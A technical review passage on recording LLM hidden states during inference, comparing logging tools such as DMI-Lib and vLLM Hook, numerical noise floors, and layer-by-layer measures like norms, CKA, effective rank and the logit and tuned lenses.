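Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, present DMI-Lib, which makes the copying part of the CUDA graph. It works like this:

1. Before the engine records its graphs, the software inserts small modules called HookPoints into the model. A HookPoint returns its input unchanged, and it can go anywhere in the model's PyTorch code, not only at the boundary of an existing module.
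2. When the model reaches a HookPoint, a GPU kernel copies the tensor into a ring buffer. This is a fixed block of GPU memory in which new data eventually overwrites old data that the software has already exported. No Python code runs at this point, so the graph can include the copy.
3. The kernel writes a 64-byte descriptor, with the copy's location and length, to memory that the CPU can read cheaply.
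4. A CPU thread checks for new descriptors and transfers the copies to the host in batches, while the GPU continues with the model's own calculations.
5. Other threads match each copy with its request and token positions, rebuild the tensors, and send them to a database.

The matching in the last step is necessary because a server processes many requests together, and the copied tensor doesn't show which rows belong to which request. The software lists the row assignments before each pass, since the requests and HookPoints for that pass are already set.

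If a large model is split across several GPUs, each GPU has its own ring buffer and exports its part of the states with a tag. The user can join the parts later.

A ring buffer helps with short bursts but not with a lasting overload. Suppose the model produces 50 GB of states per second and the link carries 40 GB per second. A 2 GB buffer fills in 0.2 seconds and a 10 GB buffer in one second, after which the system has to slow the model down or lose data.

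When its buffer runs low on space, DMI-Lib by default makes the model wait so that it can record everything. Users can instead choose best-effort mode, which stops recording some requests, either the most recent ones or those that don't match a pattern the user sets. This limits the slowdown, but the log will underrepresent busy periods. Anyone using the log to describe normal traffic would need to know which requests are missing.

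### vLLM Hook

vLLM Hook is an add-on from IBM. In its original version, it attached PyTorch forward hooks, and Yu and colleagues report that each hook copied its state to the host immediately, while the model waited. This also prevented CUDA graph replay.

Version 1, which Ko and colleagues released in November 2026, keeps the graphs by default. It reserves a fixed buffer for each layer and builds the copying operation into the graph. Code wrapped around the engine's normal functions then sorts the captured states by request and collects them. Forward hooks are still available in eager mode.

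A configuration file selects which layers and token positions to save. Saving only the last token's states is enough for many probes and keeps the transfer small. A version of IBM's *vLLM.hook* page from before the November release reports that the delay doesn't grow with prompt length when only the last token is saved. When the add-on saves every token, its states are numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's native extraction.

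Ko and colleagues describe version 1's overhead during decoding as small but give no measurements. They advise users to hook as few states as possible, because recording many can still slow the engine significantly.

### How much slower is it?

Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. In their main offline tests, they ran Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on an 80 GB H100 GPU, using 500 requests sampled from two collections of chatbot conversations. They compared each logging method with an unlogged Hugging Face run.

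Recording one hidden state per layer, plus the final normalization and the logits, added 1.0–3.3% overhead with DMI-Lib, 21.4–57.2% with NNsight, and 20.0–42.5% with a hand-written generation loop that used the built-in hidden-state option. The ordinary built-in option ran out of memory at a batch size of 64 because it kept every state on the GPU until the batch had finished.

With seven hooks per layer, the overhead averaged 3.6% for DMI-Lib (range 0.4–6.8%), 46.9% for PyTorch hooks (34.0–59.8%) and 62.3% for NNsight (54.1–71.2%).

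A smaller experiment shows where the time goes. Yu and colleagues timed Qwen3-1.7B on a prefill of 64 texts with 128 tokens each, and then on decoding:

| Method | Added time, prefill | Added time, decode |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.36% | 5.05% |
| DMI-Lib without its ring buffer | 21.63% | 63.67% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch forward hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

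The built-in option barely disturbs the model's calculations, but the model has to wait while the states transfer. The prefill produces about 970 MB of hidden states and one decoding step produces less than 8 MB, which is consistent with the large difference between the two columns. Without its ring buffer, DMI-Lib uses Python callbacks and loses the benefit of CUDA graphs. Almost all of the added time then comes from slower computation, not from the transfer.

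DMI-Lib also becomes slow when it records too much, and the choice of hooks can affect the overhead more than the choice of tool. In a prefill-only test with all 325 hooks, including the attention patterns, DMI-Lib's overhead was 575–726%, so the run took roughly seven to eight times as long. The overhead of PyTorch hooks was 807% in the same test. A small set of hooks added 12.9–31.6%. In a related test, recording only some of the requests cut the overhead from 692% to 55.8%.

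In a test of online serving, requests arrived at random at average rates from 1 to 256 per second. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per generated token at rates up to 16 requests per second. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. With vLLM Hook, users waited 152–252 milliseconds for the first token at one request per second, compared with 12–34 milliseconds without logging. But the test used the earlier version of vLLM Hook, which did not keep CUDA graphs, so the result is weak evidence of how version 1 performs.

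The same group later compared DMI-Lib with vLLM's native extraction on Qwen3-4B, using prefill only. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* gives these losses in throughput:

| Method | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 14.0% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| vLLM's native extraction | 20.4% | 34.9% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 41.7% |

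A 41.7% loss in throughput means the same work takes 72% longer. DMI-Lib also recorded about 13 times as much data per token in this test. Even so, its 14% loss at a batch size of 1 is about twice the highest loss in its main offline results, so those results do not apply to every use.

The finding that Python hooks slow a fast engine is well supported, because *OrigaMI* found the same thing independently and the cause is clear. The size of DMI-Lib's advantage over other tools is less certain, because in all these experiments its developers tested their own tool and chose the competing setups. DMI-Lib is still a research preview. According to the project's *DMI* page, it supports only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families, and its vLLM version requires turning off the cache of compiled code.

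Many projects can avoid the problem by saving the token ids and replaying the texts later on a separate machine. Logging during service is necessary mainly when a program must act on the states immediately, or when it matters that a replay differs numerically from the original run by a small amount.

### When copying changes the rounding

A slower run can still produce the same numbers, and so can a run that uses CUDA graphs. In the test from *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs*, the logits were exactly equal with and without a graph.

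A hook can change the values a model computes when it splits a fused kernel. A fused kernel can keep intermediate values in float32. If a HookPoint sits between two of its operations, the first result must be written to memory in the model's own format before the second operation begins, which adds a rounding step in a bfloat16 model.

Suppose the kernel computes 1.003 and then multiplies it by 3. Without a hook, the product is 3.009, which rounds to 3.0156 in bfloat16. With a hook between the two operations, 1.003 first rounds to 1, so the product is 3.

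Yu and colleagues checked this by comparing the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM with and without each type of HookPoint:

| What the HookPoint records | Output in bfloat16 | Output in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Token ids | identical | identical |
| Attention queries and keys | different | identical |
| Attention values and outputs | identical | identical |
| MLP input, intermediate values and output | identical | identical |
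| Final normalization and logits | identical | identical |
| Attention scores and weights | not available | not available |

"Identical" here means equal in every bit. In float32, hooks on the residual stream and layer normalizations also left the output identical. Yu and colleagues conclude that most hook placements don't change the output, but they tested one small dense model on one engine. Another model or compiler version may fuse different operations, so users still need to check their own setup.

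The exception for queries and keys probably arises because Qwen3 normalizes both and then rotates them to encode the token's position, and a compiler can fuse these operations. A hook between them returns its input unchanged but still alters values that the network later uses, so it is not quite passive under the strict definition in the first section.

Attention scores are harder to record because FlashAttention doesn't produce them as a tensor. Switching to ordinary attention makes them available, but it uses much more memory and may change the rounding because it runs a different kernel. The alternative is to record the queries and keys and compute the scores afterwards, as Ko and colleagues do in their prompt-injection detector. With DMI-Lib in bfloat16, however, the query and key hooks were the ones that changed the output.

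### Differences that exist without logging

Two unlogged runs can also differ. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Kernels usually keep their running totals in float32, which makes the rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

The order of arithmetic operations can depend on the size of the input, because the software chooses different kernels for different shapes. In the PyTorch forum thread *Inconsistent Output for Identical Inputs When Using Linear Projection*, a user ran a decoder layer on texts of 35 and 41 tokens. The first 35 tokens were the same, but the attention outputs at those positions differed slightly. Causal attention guarantees equal results only in exact arithmetic. Replay can cause the same kind of difference, because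 it processes all positions together, whereas the original run generated them one by one.

On a server, these shapes depend on other people's requests. *CoRun* gives the example of a batch with 31 tokens, which the engine pads to 32 to use a graph recorded for that size. If two more requests arrive, the batch no longer fits and the engine has to use a different graph or an eager pass. The number of other users can therefore slightly change one user's states.

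Logging can affect the output indirectly. If it slows the server down, more requests may be waiting at once, and the engine may form larger batches. The hidden states could then change even if every hook copied them perfectly.

vLLM has a batch-invariant mode that aims to remove these differences. According to *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, it replaces the usual matrix multiplication with kernels that add terms in a fixed order, whatever the batch size. It also stops FlashAttention from splitting one query's work among several workers, and it uses fixed-order versions of softmax and normalization. The post is about a failure of this mode on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, so it is worth testing the mode on the hardware in use before relying on it.

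Running the same model in a different engine can also change its output. The vLLM forum thread *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results* describes such differences between vLLM and Hugging Face as known and expected, and attributes them to kernels, batching and precision. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user reports a relative error below 0.01 in float32, which is large for a format with about seven significant digits. The user suspected either the kernels or the difference between generating a text and processing it in one pass, but didn't determine which.

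Changing even one operation can alter a model's output. GeometricAGI (2026) replaced only the normalization kernel in Qwen3-0.6B with a version from another library, and both the hidden states and the output probabilities drifted. A small error in an early layer becomes part of the residual stream, so every later layer receives a slightly different input.

In models that combine attention with recurrence, the state carried between tokens is another source of error. The forum post *The Three Horsemen of Numerical Divergence in Hybrid Models* examines the mismatch between OLMo Hybrid 7B's output probabilities in training and in generation. After 1,000 tokens, using float32 for both the recurrent states and the output layer removed about 40% of the mismatch, with each change contributing roughly half of the improvement. The rest must have other causes, and the author planned to look at kernel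 fusion next.

Rounding does not explain every difference in output. *Ekka* (University of Washington, 2026) classified silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, meaning errors that made the output wrong or worse without a crash. About 19.4% were purely numerical, and the rest came from the framework (30.6%), the model's implementation (25.5%) and the kernels (24.5%). These percentages describe known errors, not every difference a user might find, but they are a good reason not to dismiss a large gap between two engines as rounding.

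### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the difference between two recordings of the same input on the same model. It shows how large a difference must be before it could mean anything. There isn't one noise floor for a model, because the result depends on what the user allows to vary:

| What changes between recordings | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | randomness within the kernels, often exactly zero |
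| Other requests in the batch | effects of batch size and padding |
| Generation or replay | effects of processing tokens singly or together |
| The engine | different kernels and settings, and possibly bugs |

Every recording must use the same token ids. If each run generates its own text, a tiny difference can change one token, and all later states belong to different texts. Replaying a fixed text prevents this. To measure generation itself, the user can compare two runs up to the first token where they differ.

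With several recordings of one text in a list called `runs`, this code calculates a noise floor for each layer:

```python
from itertools import combinations
import torch

def rel_diff(a, b):                      # each: (depth, position, width)
    a, b = a.double(), b.double()
    return (a - b).norm(dim=-1) / a.norm(dim=-1)

d = torch.stack([rel_diff(a, b) for a, b in combinations(runs, 2)])
per_layer = d.transpose(0, 1).flatten(1)     # (depth, pairs × positions)

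typical = per_layer.median(dim=1).values
floor = per_layer.quantile(0.99, dim=1)
largest = per_layer.max(dim=1).values
```

The function divides the length of the difference by the length of the state. A result of 0.01 means the difference is 1% as long as the state. The floor here is the value that 99% of the comparisons stay below. Each layer needs its own floor, because rounding differences often grow with depth.

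Suppose the noise floor at layer 20 is 0.003 when only the batch changes and 0.01 when the engine changes. A difference of 0.006 between two versions of a model would be above the noise if both ran on the same engine, but rounding alone could explain it if they ran on different engines.

The median can hide rare but large differences, especially in a mixture-of-experts model, where rounding may send a token to a different expert. The average over all tokens can also mislead. *MoE Numeric Parity* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-MoE whose mismatch with a reference was 0.005 on text tokens but 0.296 on image tokens. The first 40 layers looked correct in layer-by-layer tests because the error in each was tiny and became visible only after accumulating. Replacing the mixture-of-experts blocks with Hugging Face's version reduced the mismatch to 0.000 for both kinds of token.

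Testing whether logging itself changes a run requires a different comparison, since an unlogged run leaves no hidden states to compare. The user can compare the logits instead:

1. Run a fixed text several times without logging, in batches of the same size and content.
2. Run it again with logging on and everything else unchanged.
3. Check whether the logged and unlogged logits differ by more than the unlogged ones differ from each other.

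If the unlogged runs agree in every bit, any difference in the logged run suggests that logging changed the output. If the unlogged runs already vary, the test can only show that the effect of logging is no larger than the usual variation. Prefill and decoding are best tested separately because they can use different kernels.

A difference above the noise floor may still be too small to matter. In another example from *MoE Numeric Parity*, the noise floor was 0.000070, and fusing the MLP's operations raised the mismatch to 0.000193. The engineers accepted this because their limit was 0.001. Fireworks AI also reports that mathematically equivalent fusions can produce different numerical results, and it judges its fixes by how close they bring the mismatch to the noise floor.

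A new engine version, GPU or attention kernel can change the noise floor, so the measurement applies only to the setup that produced it and needs repeating after an upgrade.

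## What can be measured in a transformer's layer-by-layer trace?

A full trace is too large to read directly, so researchers usually reduce it to a few quantities per layer. Most are geometric, describing the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The logit lens instead turns each state into a prediction of the next token. All of these can be calculated from a log with little compute, but differences smaller than the noise floor cannot be interpreted.

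### Length, update size and direction

For the states h(l) at one token position, the three simplest measures are:

```
norm             = ||h(l)||
relative update  = ||h(l+1) - h(l)|| / ||h(l)||
cosine           = h(l) · h(l+1) / ( ||h(l)|| ||h(l+1)|| )
```

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The cosine is 1 if two states point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here are the three measures for a trace with two coordinates and three layers:

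| State | Vector | Norm | Relative update | Cosine with previous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | | |
| h(1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| h(2) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| h(3) | (2, 4) | 4.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two layers add the same vector, (0, 1), but the second has a smaller relative update because the state is already longer. The third layer doubles the state's length, from (1, 2) to (2, 4), without changing its direction. In a pre-norm model this has almost no effect on the next block, which normalizes its input and so receives the same vector in both cases. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) states more generally that a block's computation depends far more on the direction of its input than on its scale. Length still has an indirect effect, because the same update turns a longer state less. Adding (1, 0) turns (1, 2) by 18 degrees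 but (2, 4) by only 10.

The cosine has the opposite weakness. It ignores length, but it is usually high because each layer adds to what is already there. A layer with a high cosine can still affect the output, since a small change in direction can determine which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the motion from layer to layer doesn't uniquely determine the computation.

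In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) calculated these measures for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They copied the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP, which gives 64 states per token, and analyzed the last token of each passage. The values in the residual stream grew larger with depth, and the cosine between successive states also increased. The absolute update size, which they call velocity, stayed fairly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third of the model. Attention changed the state less than the MLP did.

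Csordás and colleagues found something seemingly opposite. According to Curth and colleagues' summary, their results showed that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less to the residual stream than layers in the first half. The two findings can both be true if one group measures absolute updates and the other divides by the length of the state. In the small trace, the third layer's absolute update is more than twice the first layer's, but their relative updates are equal.

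Fernando and Guitchounts also found that, across the 1,000 passages, the correlation between a coordinate's values in consecutive states was above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. This surprised them because nothing in the architecture favors one set of axes over another. But adding an update to each state could produce such a correlation by itself. If the update is uncorrelated with the state and has half its variance, the correlation is 1/√1.5, or 0.82, whatever axes one chooses. Repeating the calculation after a random rotation would show whether the original coordinates are special.

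### A few huge coordinates, and the first token

Massive activations, the few huge coordinates that can overflow float16, also distort geometric measures. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks add the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the model, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, the seventh layer's MLP adds them and the MLPs of the last two layers cancel them. A log of that model will therefore show a jump in norm between state 6 and state 7, but only at a few tokens.

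Those tokens usually include the first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's activations can be hundreds or thousands of times as large as those of other tokens. Causal attention also lets the first token attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same special token, that token's states are the same in every trace and contain no information about the text.

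Sun and colleagues found that the MLPs responsible in Llama 2 7B act as amplifiers. For an affected coordinate, the output is roughly λ(s·x)², where x is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Tripling s·x therefore multiplies the output by about nine. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together.

Suppose the small trace had a third coordinate with a constant value of 100:

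| Step | Relative update, all coordinates | Without the large one | Cosine, all coordinates | Without the large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(0) to h(1) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| h(1) to h(2) | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| h(2) to h(3) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the large coordinate included, the trace seems to change little from layer to layer. Large values can also distort averages over tokens. If the first of ten tokens has a norm of 1,000 and the others have norms of 10, the mean norm is 109, compared with 10 when the first token is excluded.

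This code calculates the three measures without the first token and without any coordinates listed in `drop`:

```python
def geometry(h, drop=()):                  # h: (depth, position, width)
    keep = [i for i in range(h.shape[-1]) if i not in set(drop)]
    h = h[:, 1:][..., keep].double()
    step = h[1:] - h[:-1]
    norm = h.norm(dim=-1)
    relative = step.norm(dim=-1) / norm[:-1]
    cosine = torch.cosine_similarity(h[1:], h[:-1], dim=-1)
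    return norm, relative, cosine
```

If the last logged state is already normalized, it needs to be removed first. It is best to report the measures both with and without the outliers. Leaving the outliers out better describes how the model processes the text, but the model does use them. Sun and colleagues describe the near-constant states that the outliers produce as working like extra parameters, which help create attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean).

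Some models may have no such outliers. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalization, without making the model worse at predicting text. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters in which the same start-token outlier reappeared inside a separate, protected channel for the answer. Norms and cosines from two model families are therefore hard to compare until someone has checked both for outliers.

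### Matrix entropy and effective rank

The measures so far describe one token at a time. Matrix entropy describes how widely a group of states spreads out at one layer. Put N states into the rows of a matrix Z, multiply Z by its transpose to get K = ZZᵀ, and find the eigenvalues of K, which give the amount of squared length along each independent direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy is then:

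```
S = - sum over i of  p_i log(p_i)
```

The exponential of S can be read as an effective number of directions. Two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 2 directions. If both tokens are at (1, 0), the shares are 1 and 0, which gives 1 direction.

"Effective rank" is often calculated from the singular values of Z instead of their squares. For singular values of 3 and 1, using the squares gives 1.38, while using the values themselves gives 1.75. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states that effective rank is never more than exp(S), but under the singular-value definition it is never less than exp(S). Published numbers are directly comparable only if the studies used the same formula.

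Entropy also depends on the number of tokens, because ten tokens cannot span more than ten directions. A single long vector can dominate it too. For example, if ten token vectors are at right angles to each other, and the first has a norm of 1,000 while the rest have norms of 10, the effective number of directions is 1.01, but it rises to 9 when the first token is removed.

Skean and colleagues used the states at each layer of Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT models as summaries of texts, and tested them on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The researchers used entropy and several related measures to explain this result.

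They then measured the entropy of the tokens within a prompt, using Wikipedia text. In Pythia-410M it dropped sharply in the middle layers. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models, and it developed during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Mamba's curves were flatter than Pythia's according to the paper's text, but a figure caption lists both as showing pronounced changes.

Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. Their best evidence comes from AIM, a vision transformer trained this way. It had the same dip and the same mid-depth peak in accuracy, while the accuracy of four other vision transformers kept rising toward the last layer. But Mamba is also autoregressive, so its flatter curve counts against the explanation.

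Massive activations could explain much of the same pattern. Pythia is a pre-norm model, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows them emerging in early layers of Pythia 160M and persisting through the residual stream. BERT normalizes after every addition, which keeps any token's vector from growing so large, and Mamba has no attention, so it has no attention sinks. Massive activations would also fit another result from Skean and colleagues, who found that the entropy drop appeared after the residual additions and was mild in the raw attention and MLP outputs. Queipo-de Llano and colleagues argue for such a link in a 2025 paper on attention sinks and "compression valleys". Recalculating the entropy without the first token would be a simple first test in any new log.

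High entropy doesn't identify a good layer by itself either. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) measured entropy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B to choose which states to give a draft model. In both models, entropy started high, stayed low for a stretch, then peaked around layer 27 or 28. Llama's first layer also scored highly, so the selection rule had to exclude the first half of the model. In Pythia, the most useful layers were near the entropy minimum. Skean and colleagues report that their measures are strongly associated with task performance across Pythia-410M's layers. But they used distance correlation, which has no sign, so it can't show whether higher or lower entropy is better.

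A different choice of rows can reverse the trend with depth. In a shorter version of their paper, Fernando and Guitchounts report that later layers of Llama 3.1 8B spread their variance over fewer dimensions. They compared the last tokens of 1,000 texts, whereas Skean and colleagues compared the tokens within one text. Fernando and Guitchounts also fitted a single set of principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to all layers together. Later states are longer vectors, so they influence those components more, which could make later layers look simpler than they are.

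### Comparing two layers across many inputs

A cosine compares two states from one input. CKA (centered kernel alignment) instead asks whether two layers arrange a whole set of inputs in the same way. Let X hold the states of N inputs at one layer and Y their states at another, with one input per row, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version is:

```
CKA = ||XᵀY||² / ( ||XᵀX|| ||YᵀY|| )
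```

Here the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the inputs have the same relative positions at both layers, up to a rotation and a change of scale. If a layer rotated every state by 90 degrees, the cosine between successive states would be 0 but CKA would be 1. CKA is therefore suitable for comparing models with unrelated coordinates.

With too few inputs, CKA is close to 1 for any two layers. For unrelated random vectors of width D, CKA over N inputs is roughly D/(D + N). At a width of 4,096, that is 0.98 for 100 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000, so a CKA of 0.97 from 100 prompts is not evidence of similarity. Massive activations that vary between inputs also distort CKA, because it gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance.

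Hidden states in neighboring layers are normally very similar. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that a linear map can almost perfectly predict one layer's states from those of the previous layer, and that many layers can be removed with little loss.

### The logit lens

All these measures can show that a state changed, but not what the change was about. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state:

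```
p(l,t) = softmax( W_U · Norm_f( h(l,t) ) )
```

Norm_f is the final normalization, W_U is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a Llama-style model it takes one line:

```python
probs = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h)).softmax(-1)
```

Suppose the small trace belongs to a model with two tokens, A and B, where A's score is the first coordinate of the normalized state and B's is the second. The probability of B is then 0.20 at h(0), 0.50 at h(1), and 0.65 at both h(2) and h(3). It doesn't change at h(3) because the third layer only made the state longer, and normalization removes differences in length.

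Curth and colleagues state the method's assumption that the remaining layers' additions sum to zero. The lens gives the model's actual prediction only if this holds or if the additions lengthen the state without changing its direction. In practice, later layers do add something, and the lens can be badly wrong. For example, suppose the later layers always add (−3, 0) to the state. Applied to the state (2, 1), the lens favors A and gives B a probability of 0.35. But the final state will be (−1, 1), which gives B a probability of 0.88. The earlier state already contained the information needed to predict B, but in a form that the output layer could not yet decode.

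An early layer may contain the answer even when the lens produces nonsense there. The lens also misses anything that doesn't affect the next token, such as information that later positions will use.

### Do harder problems take more layers?

Curth and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether models use more of their depth on harder problems. They used the family stories described earlier, with chains of 2 to 10 relations and 100 test stories for each chain length. Every answer was a single token, so the lens could follow it at one position. They tested five model families, with models ranging from about 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

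In all the models, words for family relations became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The depth varied by model family. It was earliest in Phi-4 and latest in Qwen2.5, while in Pythia models the probability rose and fell irregularly. In some of the largest models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer to short chains began to emerge several layers before the right answer to long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did poorly at every chain length, so a difference would be harder to detect.

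This partly contradicts two earlier studies, by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, which found no evidence that harder problems use more depth. Curth and colleagues suspect that study design explains the difference, at least for Hu and colleagues, who defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over all the tokens of an answer. Such averaging could easily hide a delay at the one token that settles the answer.

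The final layers often made the prediction worse. In Phi-4-Reasoning, applying the lens to intermediate layers gave the right answer to 10-relation stories in up to 50% of cases, but the model's output was right in only 10%. The output was often a row of underscores, perhaps because the prompt lacked the format the model was trained on. In almost every model, the probability of family words dipped near the end, and Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may reduce the model's overconfidence.

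Training seems to explain at least part of the difference between families. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the answers became readable at much earlier layers, although the architecture was the same, and longer chains now took more layers. When they changed only the attention weights, using a restricted method called LoRA, the answers appeared at about the same depth as before. Full training destroyed the models' general ability to write text, so keeping a model generally useful may limit how much training can rearrange its layers.

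### Trained lenses

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for what the later layers will do. It adds a trained matrix A and a trained vector b for each layer:

```
q(l,t) = softmax( W_U · Norm_f( A_l h(l,t) + b_l ) )
```

The logit lens is the special case where A leaves the state unchanged and b is zero. Training adjusts A and b so that the lens's output matches the model's final distribution, so it needs no labels. In the example above, training could set b = (−3, 0).

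A has many entries in large models. At the width of Llama 3.3 70B, it has 67 million, so a separate A for each of the 482 hook points of Pettyjohn and colleagues would need about 32 billion. They instead learn a small correction, A = I + cUV, where c is a constant, U has only 64 columns and V has only 64 rows. This cuts the total to about 0.5 billion. They also reduce the resources needed for training by comparing the lens with the model on only a subset of the vocabulary.

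The smaller lenses are less faithful in early layers. On GPT-2 Small, a smaller lens and a full tuned lens gave the same top token 89% of the time at the last layer and 57% at the first. The full lens also matched the model's output worst in the early layers.

Trained lenses can detect signals that the logit lens misses. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested whether a detector fitted to the layer-by-layer predictions for clean multiple-choice questions could flag questions containing a prompt injection. On the 70B model, AUROC for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 0.80 with the trained lens and 0.68 with the logit lens. On SciQ, another science set, it was 0.67 with the trained lens and 0.56 with the logit lens.

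Training is a drawback for other purposes. A trained lens can use any cue in the state that helps predict the final output, so it can predict a conclusion that the model hasn't reached yet. In the two-token example, the trained lens predicts B at a layer where the state still points toward A. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to a readable answer, not what it would later become. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) likewise observed that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate steps. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, needs no training and uses the average effect that small changes in a state have on the output.

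The logit lens is better for finding the layer at which the answer appears in the model's own output format. A trained lens is better for detecting whether a hidden state predicts the answer at all, and it is necessary for model families whose middle layers are poorly aligned with the output. Running both is useful because a large gap between their results means that later layers still have to apply a predictable transformation.

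With either lens, the part of the model where something is most visible may not be the part that produces it. Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked the parts of an 8B model by how strongly toxic words appeared in their lens predictions, then by how much intervening on each part improved the model's output. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.43). MLP outputs ranked lowest for toxic words, but intervening on them improved the model's output the most.

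### Changes from token to token: StALT

Some measures combine changes across layers with changes from one token to the next. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose one called StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition). It uses the states of the generated tokens:

```
time(t,l)   = || h(l,t) - h(l,t-1) ||
layer(t,l)  = || h(l,t) - h(l-1,t) ||
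weight(t,l) = exp( layer(t,l) ) / sum over k of exp( layer(t,k) )
StALT       = average over t of [ sum over l of weight(t,l) × time(t,l) ]
```

StALT measures how much the states change from one token to the next, giving the most weight to the layers that change the current token the most. The exponential makes this weighting extreme. If three layers have updates of 10, 12 and 20, the third gets 99.96% of the weight. For most models, using only the most active layer at each token gave nearly the same results. If the last state is normalized, it needs to be removed here too, because the jump to it might be the largest "update" at every token.

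Furuya and Tanimura generated answers with vLLM, extracted the states by replay, and tested whether StALT was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. A simpler predictor is the number of tokens, since these models tend to write less when they get a problem right. The table gives AUROC for StALT first and then for a short answer:

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro, sciences |
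|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.73 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.72 |

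The first five are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. StALT does about as well as counting tokens in the Qwen3 models, and slightly better on the harder science questions. In the other two reasoning models, counting tokens works better on every benchmark. StALT measures more than length, because it still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B answers of similar length on MATH-500. But Furuya and Tanimura designed StALT around a pattern they first noticed in a Qwen3 model, so the weak results from other model families are the fairer test.

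Furuya and Tanimura also compared StALT across versions of the same underlying model. On 472 math problems with integer answers, StALT was lowest for Qwen3-4B-Base, higher for the reasoning-tuned Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, and highest with thinking on. Accuracy rose in the same order, though the tuned model's answers with thinking off were only slightly longer than the base model's. They see this as a sign that reasoning training increases internal computation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, StALT was highest with thinking off. Turning thinking on lowered it to the base model's level, even though accuracy improved substantially. They suggest that long answers to these questions contain many tokens of recalled knowledge, which dilute the average. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

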